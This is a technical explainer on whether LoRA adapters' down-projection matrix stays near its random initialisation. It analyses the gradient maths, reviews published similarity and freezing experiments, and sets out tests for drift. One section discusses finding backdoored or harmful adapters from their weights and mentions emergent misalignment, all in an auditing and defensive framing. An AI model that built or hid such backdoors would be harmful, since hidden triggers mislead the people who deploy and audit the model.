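# Does LoRA's down-projection matrix stay near its random start under long training, high rank and reinforcement learning?

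## What does it mean that a LoRA adapter's down-projection stays near random?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network with fewer computing resources. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data than before, to teach it a new task or manner. Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of these matrices. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) kept the matrices fixed and trained a small correction to each. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this reduced the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People call such a correction an adapter, and they share, load and swap adapters like other small files.

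A LoRA adapter holds two small matrices for each weight matrix it adjusts. The down-projection, A, usually starts with random values, and the up-projection, B, usually starts at zero. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues reported in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) that the similarity between trained A matrices depended on their random starting values and hardly at all on the training data, while B depended on the task. Later work found that trained A matrices lay close to where they began. Taken at face value, this means roughly half of an adapter is noise left over from initialisation. The rest of this section explains the arithmetic behind that idea and separates the different claims that "A stays random" can mean.

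### The two matrices

Take a layer whose weight matrix W accepts an input x of d_in numbers and returns d_out numbers. With an adapter attached, the layer's output h is

h = Wx + (alpha/r)BAx

W stays frozen during training. A is an r × d_in matrix, and B is a d_out × r matrix. The user picks both the rank r, which is small, and the constant alpha, which scales the adapter's output. Hu and colleagues divide alpha by r so that users don't have to retune the other settings when they change the rank.

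In the product BAx, A acts on the input x first. Each row of A is a direction in the input space, and multiplying x by A gives r numbers that measure how far x points along each of these directions. Each column of B is a pattern of change in the output, and multiplying by B adds up the r patterns, weighted by those numbers. So A determines which features of the input the adapter can respond to, and B determines the response. If x is at right angles to every row of A, the adapter has no effect, whatever B contains. The adapter can respond only to the part of x that lies in the row space of A, which is the span of its rows.

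For a square layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, W has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, which together is less than one per cent of the number in W. The row space of A covers 16 of the 4,096 input dimensions, so it matters whether those 16 are random or learned.

### Where they start

Hu and colleagues drew the entries of A from a Gaussian distribution and set B to zero. But the official code and PEFT, a widely used library for this kind of fine-tuning, draw A from a uniform distribution, according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that each entry is drawn independently from between -1/sqrt(d_in) and +1/sqrt(d_in). With 4,096 inputs, the limits are about ±0.016.

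The choice between a Gaussian and a uniform distribution matters little here, and less than the scale. Under the uniform rule, each row of A has a length of about 0.58 regardless of the layer's width. In thousands of dimensions, independent random rows are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so the initial matrix, A0, produces r almost independent random projections of the input.

B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original. *LARC* (2026) shows that if A also started at zero, both gradients would vanish and plain gradient descent would never change either matrix. One matrix therefore has to start away from zero, and by convention it is A.

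### Why training reaches B first

The gradient shows how the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) would change if each parameter rose slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and moves every parameter in the opposite direction. The step size is the learning rate times the size of the gradient, so a parameter with a tiny gradient barely moves. Adam, the usual optimiser for LoRA, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and uses them to rescale the step so that its size depends little on the size of the gradient.

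Write L for the loss and G for its gradient with respect to the full weight matrix, a table of the same shape as W. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) gets both adapter gradients from one fact. To first order, the change in the loss is the sum, over all entries, of G times the change in the layer's effective weight. A small change in B alters that weight by (alpha/r) times the change times A; a small change in A alters it by (alpha/r)B times the change. Hence

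dL/dB = (alpha/r) G Aᵀ

dL/dA = (alpha/r) Bᵀ G

where the raised T marks a transposed matrix. B's gradient is the full gradient seen through A, and A's gradient is the full gradient seen through B. At the first step B is zero, so the gradient of A is exactly zero and only B moves.

Under SGD with learning rate η, that first step sets B to -η(alpha/r)G A0ᵀ, and the layer's weight changes by

-η(alpha/r)² G A0ᵀA0

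Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by -ηG. The extra factor A0ᵀA0 is a random matrix of rank r, which keeps only the part of the gradient in the row space of A0. Averaged over many random draws of A0, the step points along the full gradient, as *LARC* also shows, but any one draw covers only r directions. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) starts from a similar formula and describes A as a random perturbation of the gradient, with little role in storing knowledge.

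A begins to move at the second step. Substituting the new B into A's gradient gives a change of η²(alpha/r)² A0 G₀ᵀG₁, where G₀ and G₁ are the full gradients at the first and second steps. Because this change scales with η², halving the learning rate η cuts it to a quarter, while B's first step only halves. This is the simplest reason to expect A to lag behind B. If the gradient held steady for T steps, B would grow in proportion to ηT and A would drift in proportion to (ηT)², so the lag is limited to short runs with small steps. The calculation also assumes SGD. Adam cancels much of the effect because it enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are small.

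A's gradient is zero at initialisation because B starts at zero, which can mislead anyone who uses gradients to judge which parameters matter. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) describes how a method that scores parameters by their gradient at initialisation gives every entry of A a score of zero, on any task. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that builds its starting values from the pretrained weights, avoids this problem because its B starts with nonzero values.

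### Three claims that come apart

People who say that A stays random may mean that A hardly moves during training, that one can freeze A at A0 and train only B without losing performance, or that the trained A holds no information about the task. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The matrix A can stay close to its random start even when freezing it there would lose most of the useful signal. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has 4,096-dimensional inputs, so that A is a single row, and that this row starts with length 1. Suppose also that the task depends on the input's component along a unit vector u, which has a standard deviation of 1, and that every other direction carries irrelevant noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A random row typically has an overlap with u of only about 1/64. If A is frozen at that row, the output it passes to B accounts for about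 2 per cent of the variance in the signal. If training adds 0.1u to the row, the output accounts for about 57 per cent, although the row's cosine similarity with its starting value is still 0.995, which most people would call unchanged. The change consists entirely of information about the task, so subtracting the starting row A0 from the trained row would reveal u.

Something similar may happen in real models. In *IPA*, Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for Flan-T5, a text-to-text language model, on 27 reasoning tasks, and each trained A stayed close to its start. In a separate experiment on commonsense questions, freezing A lowered LoRA's average accuracy by half a point on Llama-3 8B (85.5 to 85.0 per cent) and by 3.8 points on Llama-2 7B (77.6 to 73.8). The two experiments used different models and data, so they do not prove that A both stayed close to its start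 and mattered in a single run. Yin and colleagues also kept the same learning rate when they froze A, and a rate chosen for the frozen case might have narrowed the gap. Still, the difference between the two Llama models is a reason not to conclude that A can be frozen just because it moved little.

The reverse also happens: freezing A can be harmless even where A would have moved a long way. Zhu and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose the inputs to a layer span at most r directions, so that every input is x = Fn for a fixed matrix F and a list n of r numbers. Pick any trained pair A*, B* and a random matrix Q of the same shape as A. Then

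B*A*x = [B*A*F(QF)⁻¹]Qx

The bracket is another up-projection, so an adapter with A frozen at Q and B equal to the bracket does exactly what the trained adapter does on every input that occurs. Freezing A therefore doesn't limit what the adapter can express, even if the trained A* is far from its starting point and clearly reflects the task. Real inputs don't fit this assumption exactly, but the closer they come, the less we can infer from a good score with frozen A about what a trained A contains.

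A can also move without learning anything. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters a little at every step, might halve every entry of A over a long run. The distance from A0 would then be half of A0's length, but the row space would be unchanged and would contain no information about the task.

The claim about information is the hardest of the three to support, because the usual measurements compare whole matrices. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarisation. The two A matrices were highly similar when both runs used the same random seed, but runs with different seeds produced A matrices with little in common, even on the same task. Earlier work had attributed such similarity to knowledge that the tasks share, whereas Ban and Ji attribute it mainly to the shared start.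 Their explanation seems right, but a similarity score dominated by A0 would be much the same whether the small change from A0 was noise or, as in the rank-1 example, the direction the task depends on.

A's position in the formula doesn't prevent it from learning, either. Zhu and colleagues show that in linear regression, when B is frozen at a random value and only A trains, the best A is the desired weight change projected onto the outputs that B can reach. Liu and colleagues found a related reversal when both matrices train. The output directions of the weight change generally turned more than the input directions when B started at zero, and the input directions generally turned more when A did. Much of the contrast between the two matrices therefore comes from which one starts at zero, but not all of it. In the same regression setting, Zhu and colleagues prove that training only B fits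 at least as well as training only A, with high probability when the layer is much wider than the rank, because a random A discards part of the input while a random B makes part of the required output unreachable.

### What is at stake for someone reading the weights

An adapter found online may not come with an honest description of its purpose, so researchers have begun to infer it from the weights. *W2T* (2026) predicts attributes of the training data from adapter weights with a linear classifier. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a trigger is in the input, and reports perfect separation of backdoored from clean adapters on its held-out test set without running the models. If A is random, the input side of BA reflects the random seed, and only B is informative about training. Some methods already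 look mainly at the output side. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which aims to detect image adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, represents each weight change by its leading left singular vector, the output direction in which the change is strongest. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) also takes its direction features from left singular vectors. When A is random, these vectors are almost the same for BA as for B alone, because the rows of a random A are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. If A has learned, the same methods can miss which inputs set off the behaviour, which an auditor checking for a backdoor would also want to know.

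### Where the finding is in doubt

The measurements by Zhu and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Ban and Ji all come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives the answers in its training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each answer's score with the mean score for a group of answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues found that at small learning rates, GRPO turned the output directions of the weight change much faster than SFT did. But they compared later checkpoints with the fifth step of training rather than with A0, so their result doesn't show how far A drifts from its random start.

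It is doubtful that A stays near its random start under large learning rates or long schedules. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that under Adam each entry of A moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Enough steps, or large enough ones, could therefore replace the starting values altogether. A is also protected at the outset because B is small, but this protection doesn't last through long runs. Thinking Machines found that by the end of its full supervised runs, B had a larger spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) than A. Rank and alpha matter too, because they change how strongly the adapter acts and therefore which learning rate suits it.

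The remaining doubtful cases are adapters whose task depends unusually heavily on distinguishing between inputs. A backdoored adapter has to distinguish inputs that contain the trigger from inputs that don't. Rank-1 adapters, which researchers have used to study emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data), have only one input direction per layer for making any distinction, and a random direction may be a poor choice.

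## What did the experiments behind the finding measure?

The similarity experiment by Zhu and colleagues compared trained adapters with one another, not with their starting values. Yin and colleagues cite that work, among others, for the claim that the down-projection matrix, A, stays close to its random start, but the experiment supports that claim only with further argument. Two later papers measured A's movement more directly, in small supervised runs.

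### Adapters that share a task or a seed

Zhu and colleagues trained adapters for RoBERTa-large, a text model with 355 million parameters, on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English comprehension tests. The model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases in MRPC, whether one sentence follows from another in RTE, how close two sentences are in meaning in STS-B, and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA. They trained on MRPC with five random seeds to vary A0 while keeping the data the same, on all four tasks with a single seed to vary the data while keeping A0 the same, and on the four tasks with different seeds to vary both.

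| What the runs shared | Trained A matrices | Trained B matrices |
|---|---|---|
| The task (MRPC, five seeds) | dissimilar | similar |
| The seed (four tasks) | similar | dissimilar |
| Neither | dissimilar | dissimilar |

The experiments used a score from canonical correlation analysis to compare the row spaces of two A matrices or the column spaces of two B matrices. The score equals 1 when the spaces coincide, and two random A matrices of rank 8 in a layer with 1,024 inputs would score about 0.008. Comparing the matrices entry by entry would have been misleading, because different matrices can make the same adapter. For any invertible r × r matrix C, BC and C⁻¹A have the same product as B and A.

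The first training step may explain why B came out similar across seeds even though each B trained against a different random A. That step sets B to a multiple of G A0ᵀ, where G is the gradient and A0 is the random starting value of A, so every column of B is a mixture of the columns of G. If a few output directions dominate G, B will span roughly those directions whatever A0 is.

The results for A rule out two kinds of large movement. If training had moved A far towards directions fixed by the data, the five MRPC runs would have ended with similar A matrices despite their different starts. The four runs with a common seed would have ended with very different A matrices if training had moved A far in directions specific to each task.

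Smaller movements could have gone unnoticed. If two runs start from the same A0 and each row of A drifts by a fraction δ of its starting length, in unrelated directions, the score in a wide layer is about 1/(1 + δ²)². By this calculation, a score of 0.9 is compatible with a drift of 23 per cent, more than twice the drift that raised the usable signal from 2 to 57 per cent in the rank-1 example above.

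Runs that share a seed could end with similar A matrices even after drifting far from A0, if all four tasks pushed A the same way. The runs with different seeds make this less likely, since a common destination would have made their A matrices similar too. The score also depends only on A's row space, so it wouldn't change if training doubled every entry of A or mixed its rows.

### Starting B at random instead

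Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparisons with A starting at zero and B at random uniform values. The pattern reversed, as they had expected given how much initialisation matters in deep learning. This weakens the idea that A looks random because it sits on the input side. A matrix that starts at random can keep most of its starting values and still learn, while any nonzero values in a matrix that starts at zero must come from training.

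They thought the reversal was incomplete, though. When A started at zero, the A matrices from different seeds on the same task were less alike on average than, presumably, the B matrices in the conventional runs. They took this as a further sign that B matters more.

But the starting scale may explain some of that difference. Zhu and colleagues report test scores for runs in which both matrices trained and B started from the uniform distribution that LoRA normally uses for A. These runs averaged 69.3 on GLUE, against 87.6 when B started with orthonormal columns (perpendicular to one another and of length 1). Their RTE accuracy was 57.4 per cent, not far above guessing between two answers, and their CoLA score was 21.3, plus or minus 36. The usual rule draws larger random values for a matrix with fewer columns. The number of columns is the width of the layer's input for A but the rank for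 B, so at rank 8 the entries of B would have been about eleven times as large as those of a normal A. If the reversed similarity runs used the same starting values, some of them may have failed to learn, which would make their A matrices less alike for reasons unrelated to A's role.

### How far A moved in two later checks

Yin and colleagues compared A with its initial value, A0, in their Flan-T5 runs. They trained one adapter on each of 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems for language models. Every adapter started from the same A0 and trained on only a few examples until its loss on them reached zero. For each task, they joined the entries of A from every adapted layer into one long vector and computed its cosine similarity with the same vector at initialisation. They based their finding that A stayed close to its start on these 27 similarities.

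This is the most direct evidence in the three papers, but a single cosine for the whole model can mask large changes in individual layers. If A became orthogonal to its start in one layer out of a hundred and did not change in the others, the overall cosine would still be 0.99.

The researchers also compared the tasks with one another. The A vectors were about equally similar for every pair of tasks. The B vectors formed groups of similar tasks, and the weight changes from full fine-tuning formed nearly the same groups. The researchers concluded that B captures almost all the information that distinguishes the tasks.

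However, for full fine-tuning they compared changes from the pretrained weights, while for A they compared the trained values without subtracting A0. B's trained values are already changes, because B starts at zero. Suppose each A drifted by a tenth of its starting length, at right angles to A0. The cosine between two tasks would then be 1 if their drifts were identical and 0.99 if they were unrelated, so the plot would look uniform even if the drifts had blocks. Subtracting A0 first would have shown whether A had blocks as well.

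Ban and Ji compared seeds on LLaMA2-7B using examples from Dolly-15K, a set of written instructions and answers. They also split training data between two clients, as in federated learning, where separate machines train on their own data and a server combines the results. The A matrices again resembled each other only when they shared a seed.

On the Dolly tasks, B matrices trained with different seeds were more alike than the A matrices, even across tasks, whereas in RoBERTa the B matrices for different tasks were dissimilar. This is possibly because both Dolly tasks used the same instruction template and called for English answers, so B had to learn some of the same things for both.

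Ban and Ji then compared checkpoints from the same run. They used the second training step as the baseline because B is zero at initialisation and a zero matrix has no direction. A has had little time to change by then, so the comparison approximates drift from A0. By the end of training, the row space of A had changed very little, while the column space of B had changed a great deal. The change in B is less informative than it looks, because B is still tiny after two steps and almost any later learning will change its direction. The same amount of movement changes A's direction much less because A starts at full size.

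They also separated changes in the length of each column from changes in its direction, and found that A changed mainly in length while B accounted for most of the change in direction. They took this as a sign that A acts as a fixed projector. But A can also learn about the input through changes in length. Each column of A holds the weights with which one input feature enters the adapter, so if some columns grow and others shrink, the adapter becomes more sensitive to some features than to others. In these runs, the changes in length were also small. Qwen2-7B, trained on 3,000 English examples from another dataset, showed the same pattern.

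Ban and Ji also tested whether sharing A or sharing B passes on more knowledge. They had eight clients each train on a different language task and exchange one of the two matrices, then scored every client on all the tasks. The average ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was 66.3 when the clients shared B and 44.3 when they shared A. This supports the view that B carries most of the task knowledge. But clients that share only A each keep a B trained on their own task, so they would probably do badly on the other tasks whatever A had learned.

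### Scores with one matrix frozen

Zhu and colleagues tested whether A needs to train, which none of these similarity measurements shows. They trained only B, with A frozen at a random matrix with orthonormal rows, and compared this with training only A, with B frozen at random. The table gives some of their results. They tested Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The last four rows come from an image classifier trained on pictures of one style or from one location and tested on the same kind or on new ones. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, summarisation scores are ROUGE-1, the GLUE average mixes measures, and the rest are accuracies.

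| Test | Both trained | Only B trained | Only A trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLUE, average of seven tasks (rank 8) | 87.2 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| MNLI, a GLUE task (rank 8) | 90.3 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| CoLA, a GLUE task (rank 8) | 64.4 | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| RTE, a GLUE task (rank 8) | 84.1 | 82.8 | 77.1 |
| XSum summaries (rank 8 for both, 16 for one) | 43.8 | 42.9 | 42.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries (rank 8 for both, 16 for one) | 44.0 | 43.7 | 43.4 |
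| MMLU (rank 32) | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.5 |
| OfficeHome, same style (rank 8) | 78.5 | 77.7 | 72.4 |
| OfficeHome, new styles (rank 8) | 74.5 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| VLCS, new sources (rank 8) | 56.4 | 75.8 | 72.5 |
| TerraIncognita, same location (rank 8) | 87.3 | 79.9 | 78.7 |

On GLUE, training only B matched ordinary LoRA, while training only A scored about two points lower. (The main results table gives 84.2 for training only A, but the seven scores average 85.1, as the appendix reports.) Most of the gap comes from CoLA and RTE. On MNLI, the largest task, training only A did about as well as training only B.

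The MMLU result is hard to use because one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. For training only B at rank 32, the simple mean of the four subject groups is 43.0, but the printed average is 45.4. In the table's other rows, the two figures differ by less than a point. Training only A also scored higher than training only B in three of the four groups.

Training A helped on some tasks. On XSum, training both matrices at rank 8 scored almost a point higher than training only B at rank 16, which uses the same number of parameters. The difference was much larger on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs. Ordinary LoRA reached 87.3 per cent at the training location, while training only B reached 79.9 per cent, or 80.5 per cent with the rank doubled. Zhu and colleagues describe this dataset as difficult to fit with low-rank adapters. They didn't measure how far A moved on it,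 so the gain could have come from a large drift or a small one in a useful direction.

Freezing A did best on pictures unlike the training data, especially on VLCS, though not on every collection. The researchers link this to a bound on the gap between training and test performance. The bound grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so freezing one matrix shrinks it by a factor of √2 when a layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Freezing B shrinks the bound just as much, so the bound can't explain why B is the better matrix to train.

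The frozen matrix doesn't have to be random. Accuracy on RTE was 84.1 per cent with a random A and 83.5 per cent with a banded A, whose nonzero entries lie in a diagonal strip. It fell to 52.7 per cent when A's rows depended on one another, and to 50.9 per cent, close to guessing, when its columns did. A frozen A apparently works if it gives B enough distinct measurements of the input, which a random matrix easily does.

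### Why freezing B usually costs more

Zhu and colleagues explain the asymmetry with linear regression. Suppose a layer's weights should change by Δ, so that its output for an input x should change by Δx. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The total variance of Δx is then Tr(ΔΣΔᵀ), where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They ask how much of this variance an adapter can account for when one of its matrices is fixed.

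Freezing A at a matrix Q with orthonormal rows projects the inputs. B receives only the r numbers in Qx and must predict the missing output from them. Ordinary least squares gives the best B as ΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹, and by their Lemma 4.1 the adapter recovers

Tr[QΣΔᵀΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹]

Freezing B at a matrix U with orthonormal columns projects the outputs. A receives the whole input, but the adapter can change the output in only r directions. The best A is UᵀΔ, and by Lemma 4.2 the adapter recovers

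Tr[UᵀΔΣΔᵀU]

A random U recovers an average share of r/d_out, whatever the inputs look like, because no choice of A can reach the output directions outside U. At rank 8 with 1,024 outputs, this share is 0.8 per cent.

Freezing A can do better because inputs are often redundant, so much of x can be inferred from a few measurements of it. If the inputs span no more than r directions, any random A preserves all the information in them, which is the extreme case from the previous section. The lemmas also cover the cases in between. If the inputs vary equally along 100 of 1,024 directions and not at all along the others, a frozen random A of rank 8 recovers 8 per cent of the missing output on average, ten times as much as a frozen random B. If the inputs vary equally in all 1,024 directions, both recover 0.8 per cent.

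Theorem 4.3, the general result from the previous section that freezing A almost always fits at least as well as freezing B in very wide layers, seems to need a further condition. If a task depends on a single input direction with a variance of 0.1, and every other direction has a variance of 1, then by Lemma 4.1 freezing A recovers only about 0.08 per cent of the missing output on average, against 0.8 per cent for freezing B. This example satisfies the eigenvalue condition in the proof that Zhu and colleagues published in the conference version. Freezing A works better when the task depends on directions in which the inputs vary more than average. That may be the usual case, but a faint or rare input feature could be an exception.

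The theorem also compares freezing A with freezing B, so it doesn't show that A can do without training. If the task depends on just one of the 100 input directions above, freezing A at rank 8 still recovers 8 per cent on average. Training both matrices can recover everything, because a row of A can then align with that direction. Frozen-A adapters in real models do far better than 8 per cent, presumably because many layers have adapters and the same information reaches the model by several routes. For nonlinear models, Zhu and colleagues show that the gradients contain the same two projections, but they don't prove a theorem about the resulting loss.

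### The training conditions

How far these results extend depends on the experiments' settings, which are only partly known for some key measurements. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the batch size is the number of examples per batch.

| Experiment | Model and data | Rank | Alpha | Learning rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, similarity | RoBERTa-large; four GLUE tasks with about 2,500 to 8,600 examples each | not given | not given | not given | not given |
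| Zhu and colleagues, GLUE scores | RoBERTa-large; seven tasks with about 2,500 to 393,000 examples each | 8, 16 | 2r | 0.0005 | 15 or 25 epochs, batch size 48 |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | BART-large; about 204,000 and 287,000 articles | 8, 16 | 2r | 0.0005 | 15 or 25 epochs, batch size 48 |
| Zhu and colleagues, MMLU | Llama-2-7B; about 52,000 Alpaca examples | 32, 64 | 2r | 0.0005 | 25 epochs, batch size 48 |
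| Zhu and colleagues, images | Vision transformer; one style or location from each of four collections | 8, 16 | 2r | not given | 20,000 steps on TerraIncognita |
| Yin and colleagues, similarity | Flan-T5; 27 tasks with a few examples each | not given | not given | not given | until training loss reached zero |
| Ban and Ji, two tasks | LLaMA2-7B; Dolly classification and summarisation | 8 | not given | 0.0003 | 3 epochs, batch size 32 |
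| Ban and Ji, two clients | LLaMA2-7B; 1,493 Dolly examples each | 8 | not given | 0.0003 | 3 epochs, batch size 32 |
| Ban and Ji, second model | Qwen2-7B; 3,000 examples | 8 | not given | 0.0003 | 3 epochs, batch size 32 |

None of the three papers names the optimiser for its similarity runs, but it was probably a form of Adam in each case. Yin and colleagues used Adam for their main benchmarks, and the code from Zhu and colleagues builds on the Hugging Face Transformers library, whose training loop uses a version of Adam by default.

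The number of steps also has to be estimated. If the RoBERTa similarity runs used the published GLUE settings, they lasted between about 800 steps for RTE and 2,700 for CoLA. This estimate is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues' example command for RTE uses a learning rate of 0.0004 and 20 epochs, while the paper lists 0.0005 and 15. Ban and Ji accumulated gradients over two batches before each update, so their two-client runs lasted about 70 steps if each batch held 32 examples, or 140 if the two batches together held 32.

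These runs were short, but long enough for A to change substantially. Under Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, 70 steps in the same direction would move an entry of A by about 0.02. In a LLaMA2-7B layer with 4,096 inputs, the starting values lie within ±0.016. So if Ban and Ji used Adam with the usual starting values, A probably stayed close to its start because its steps were smaller than 0.0003 or partly cancelled one another.

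Some of the runs that produced only test scores were much longer. At the published settings, MNLI would have taken about 205,000 steps and Alpaca about 27,000. Zhu and colleagues don't report comparing trained A with A0 in these runs, so the results are evidence about whether A needs to be trained, but not about how far training moves it from A0.

All the measurements of A come from supervised fine-tuning, at rank 8 wherever the rank is known. None of the experiments varied the learning rate, rank or alpha while tracking A, or gave A and B different learning rates. None included reinforcement learning, rank-1 adapters, or adapters trained to contain a backdoor or behave harmfully. Ban and Ji adapted only the query projections, one of several weight matrices in each attention layer, so their results don't show what A does in the feed-forward layers.

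## How can one tell whether a trained down-projection is still random?

Which test one can use depends on whether one still has A0, the starting value of the down-projection A. If so, one can measure how far training moved A and in which directions. Otherwise, one can only check whether A looks like a fresh random draw, and it may pass that check even after training has changed it considerably. The example numbers below are calculated, not measured, and assume a layer with 4,096 inputs, rank 16 and the default uniform starting values unless otherwise stated.

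### Comparing A with its starting value

Adapter files normally contain the trained A and B but not A0. Whoever ran the training can save A0, or regenerate it from the random seed if the software creates the layers in the same order as before. The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity

cos(A, A0) = ⟨A, A0⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖A0‖)

where ⟨A, A0⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. An unchanged A scores 1. Two independent random matrices score close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(r·d_in), or about 0.004. This spread is so small that someone who has lost the seed can simply try the common ones. A cosine of 0.5 with one of the candidates would be 128 standard deviations from chance. If no candidate matches, either the seed was a different one or training has replaced A0 altogether.

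The relative drift is

‖A − A0‖ / ‖A0‖

The relative drift is 0 for an unchanged matrix and about 1.41 for an unrelated matrix of the same size. A drift of relative size δ at right angles to A0 gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + δ²), which falls slowly at first, to 0.995 at 10 per cent drift, 0.89 at 50 per cent and 0.71 at 100 per cent. If only the scale of A changes, as under weight decay, the relative drift rises but the cosine stays at 1, so it helps to report both. Ban and Ji measured the change in direction by taking one minus the cosine between the old and new values of each column and averaging over the columns.

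Principal angles compare the row spaces of A and A0 instead of their entries. To find them, take one unit vector from each space so that the angle between the two is as small as possible, then repeat the search at right angles to the vectors already chosen, r times in all. In practice, let Q and Q0 be matrices whose columns are orthonormal and span the two row spaces. The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and *JIVEAdapter* (2026) gives a short proof of the classical result that the singular values of Q0ᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles. The usual summary is the subspace overlap

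(1/r) ‖Q0ᵀQ‖²

which is the average squared cosine. It is 1 when the spaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Two random r-dimensional subspaces overlap by r/d_in on average, which is 0.004 here. For four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a chance overlap of 0.00078 and confirms it by simulation. The subspaces linked to a model's persona in different subject areas overlapped by 0.513, about 657 times the chance value. An overlap well below 1 can therefore be strong evidence that two subspaces are related.

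The same goes for angles. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces of a model's roughly 4,000-dimensional internal state. In 4,096 dimensions, an angle of 85 degrees between two single rows is more than five standard deviations from the 90-degree average for random rows, though the rows may look unrelated.

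At high rank, the overlap expected by chance is no longer negligible. Two unrelated row spaces of rank 1,024 overlap by 0.25, and at full rank the overlap is always 1. To compare ranks, one can rescale the overlap s to (s − r/d_in)/(1 − r/d_in), which makes the chance value 0 at any rank below d_in.

### Why a high cosine doesn't rule out learning

Under the default initialisation, the entries of A have a standard deviation of about 0.009, and each row has a length of about 0.577. For any fixed unit direction v in the input space, such as one that separates two topics, a row's initial dot product with v averages zero and also has a standard deviation of about 0.009.

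If training then adds a drift of 10 per cent of the row's length, all of it along v, the cosine with the starting row is still 0.995, as in the earlier rank-1 example. But the overlap with v rises by 0.058, which is 6.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an overlap this large less than once in a billion draws. The cosine stays high because it depends on all 4,096 dimensions. A random row has about 1/4,096 of its squared length along v, and the drift adds about 1/100, which is a small part of the row but roughly 41 times the chance amount.

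The calculation holds only if v was fixed before anyone looked at A. Every row overlaps with its own direction by 64 standard deviations, so that overlap is not evidence of training. Among 4,096 perpendicular directions, the largest overlap should reach about 3.8 standard deviations by chance. Picking the most striking layer raises the overlap expected by chance further. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in comparisons of models' internal representations, where taking the maximum over layers changes the chance level of the score.

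When A0 is available, it is better to subtract it and study the drift D = A − A0. If a few singular values of D are much larger than the rest, the rows have moved in common directions. If the drifts from runs on the same task with different seeds overlap by much more than r/d_in, those directions must come from the data.

Even then, the drift may not be useful. Each term in a batch's gradient is an output error times an input, so SGD moves the rows of A only within the span of the training inputs. The drift would lean towards directions in which the inputs vary strongly even if the training answers were shuffled. A run on shuffled answers would show how much alignment arises this way.

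### Testing A when its starting value is lost

If A0 is lost, the entries of A may still show that it has moved. The default rule draws every entry from within ±0.0156, so any entry outside that range has moved. The test is sensitive, since a drift of only 10 per cent, spread over the whole matrix, pushes 2 to 3 per cent of the entries out of range. It fails if weight decay has pulled the entries back inside, and it doesn't apply to a Gaussian start, which has no limits. For a Gaussian A with 65,536 entries, the same drift would raise the variance by 1 per cent, which is less than two standard deviations of the variation expected by chance.

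The singular values of a large random matrix follow a known pattern, the Marchenko–Pastur law. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) gives the formula for weight matrices at initialisation. For A, with entries of standard deviation σ, the singular values should lie between

σ√d_in (1 − √(r/d_in)) and σ√d_in (1 + √(r/d_in))

At rank 16, this range is 0.54 to 0.61, so the singular values are nearly equal. At rank 256, it is 0.43 to 0.72. The law holds for both uniform and Gaussian starts.

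Researchers have long used random matrix theory to look for learning in ordinary weight matrices. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the Marchenko–Pastur law suits this purpose better than two more famous results because weight matrices are rarely symmetric and training yields only one copy of each. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that most singular values in trained networks still followed a modified version of the law, and argued that the learned information was in a few large ones. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) describes the resulting working rule, which treats singular values inside the range the law predicts as noise and those outside it as signal.

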